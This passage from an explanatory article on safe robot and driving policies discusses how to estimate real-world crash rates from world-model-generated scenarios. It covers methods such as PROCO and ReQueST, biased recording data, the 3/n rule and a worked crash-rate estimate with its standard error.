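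Xue and colleagues prove that adding PROCO does not make a policy less safe by causing it to underestimate danger in the recorded states. The proof does not guarantee safer behaviour. For a two-legged walking robot with a speed limit, adding PROCO raised the cost from 0.00 to 2.08 with LSPC and from 0.39 to 2.83 with CAPS.

### How often a generated accident would really happen

ReQueST, latent safety filters and PROCO don't need the natural probability of an accident, because they learn which situations to avoid. An engineer needs that probability to estimate how often the finished policy will crash.

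Some world models assign a probability to each run, as in ReQueST's formula for choosing queries. An engineer could calculate importance weights using this probability in place of the natural one, but the result would be the crash rate in the model's world. If 15,000 recorded runs contain no accident of a certain kind, its true rate under the same conditions could still be as high as one in 5,000, by the 3/n rule. The model's rate may fall anywhere in that range or outside it, and generating more runs with the model does not correct it.

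The way the recordings were made may also change how often failures appear in them. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately spilled sweets in 150 of their 1,300 recordings, or 11.5%, so that share doesn't measure how often a robot in a kitchen would spill them. Xue and colleagues removed all the violations from their recordings. A network that reproduced these frequencies perfectly would generate failures far too often in the first case and never in the second.

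A generated scene can still supply part of the estimate. Suppose that a developer uses a world model to produce 1,000 traffic scenes in which a pedestrian steps into the road, and that the policy hits the pedestrian in 20 of them. If separate traffic records show ten such incidents in 100,000 trips, the estimated crash rate is

(10/100,000) × (20/1,000) = 2 in a million trips

The second factor is correct only if the physics is right and the pedestrians appear at the same distances and speeds as in real traffic. Scenes can look convincing without meeting either condition. The developer can check the physics by starting the model from recorded near-misses and comparing its predictions with what happened next. The developer can also check the distances and speeds against the traffic records.

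Even if both are right, the estimate has a standard error of about 39%. Generating 100,000 scenes instead of 1,000 would reduce the error only to about 32%, because the first factor would still be estimated from ten real incidents. To reduce it further, the developer needs records of more trips.
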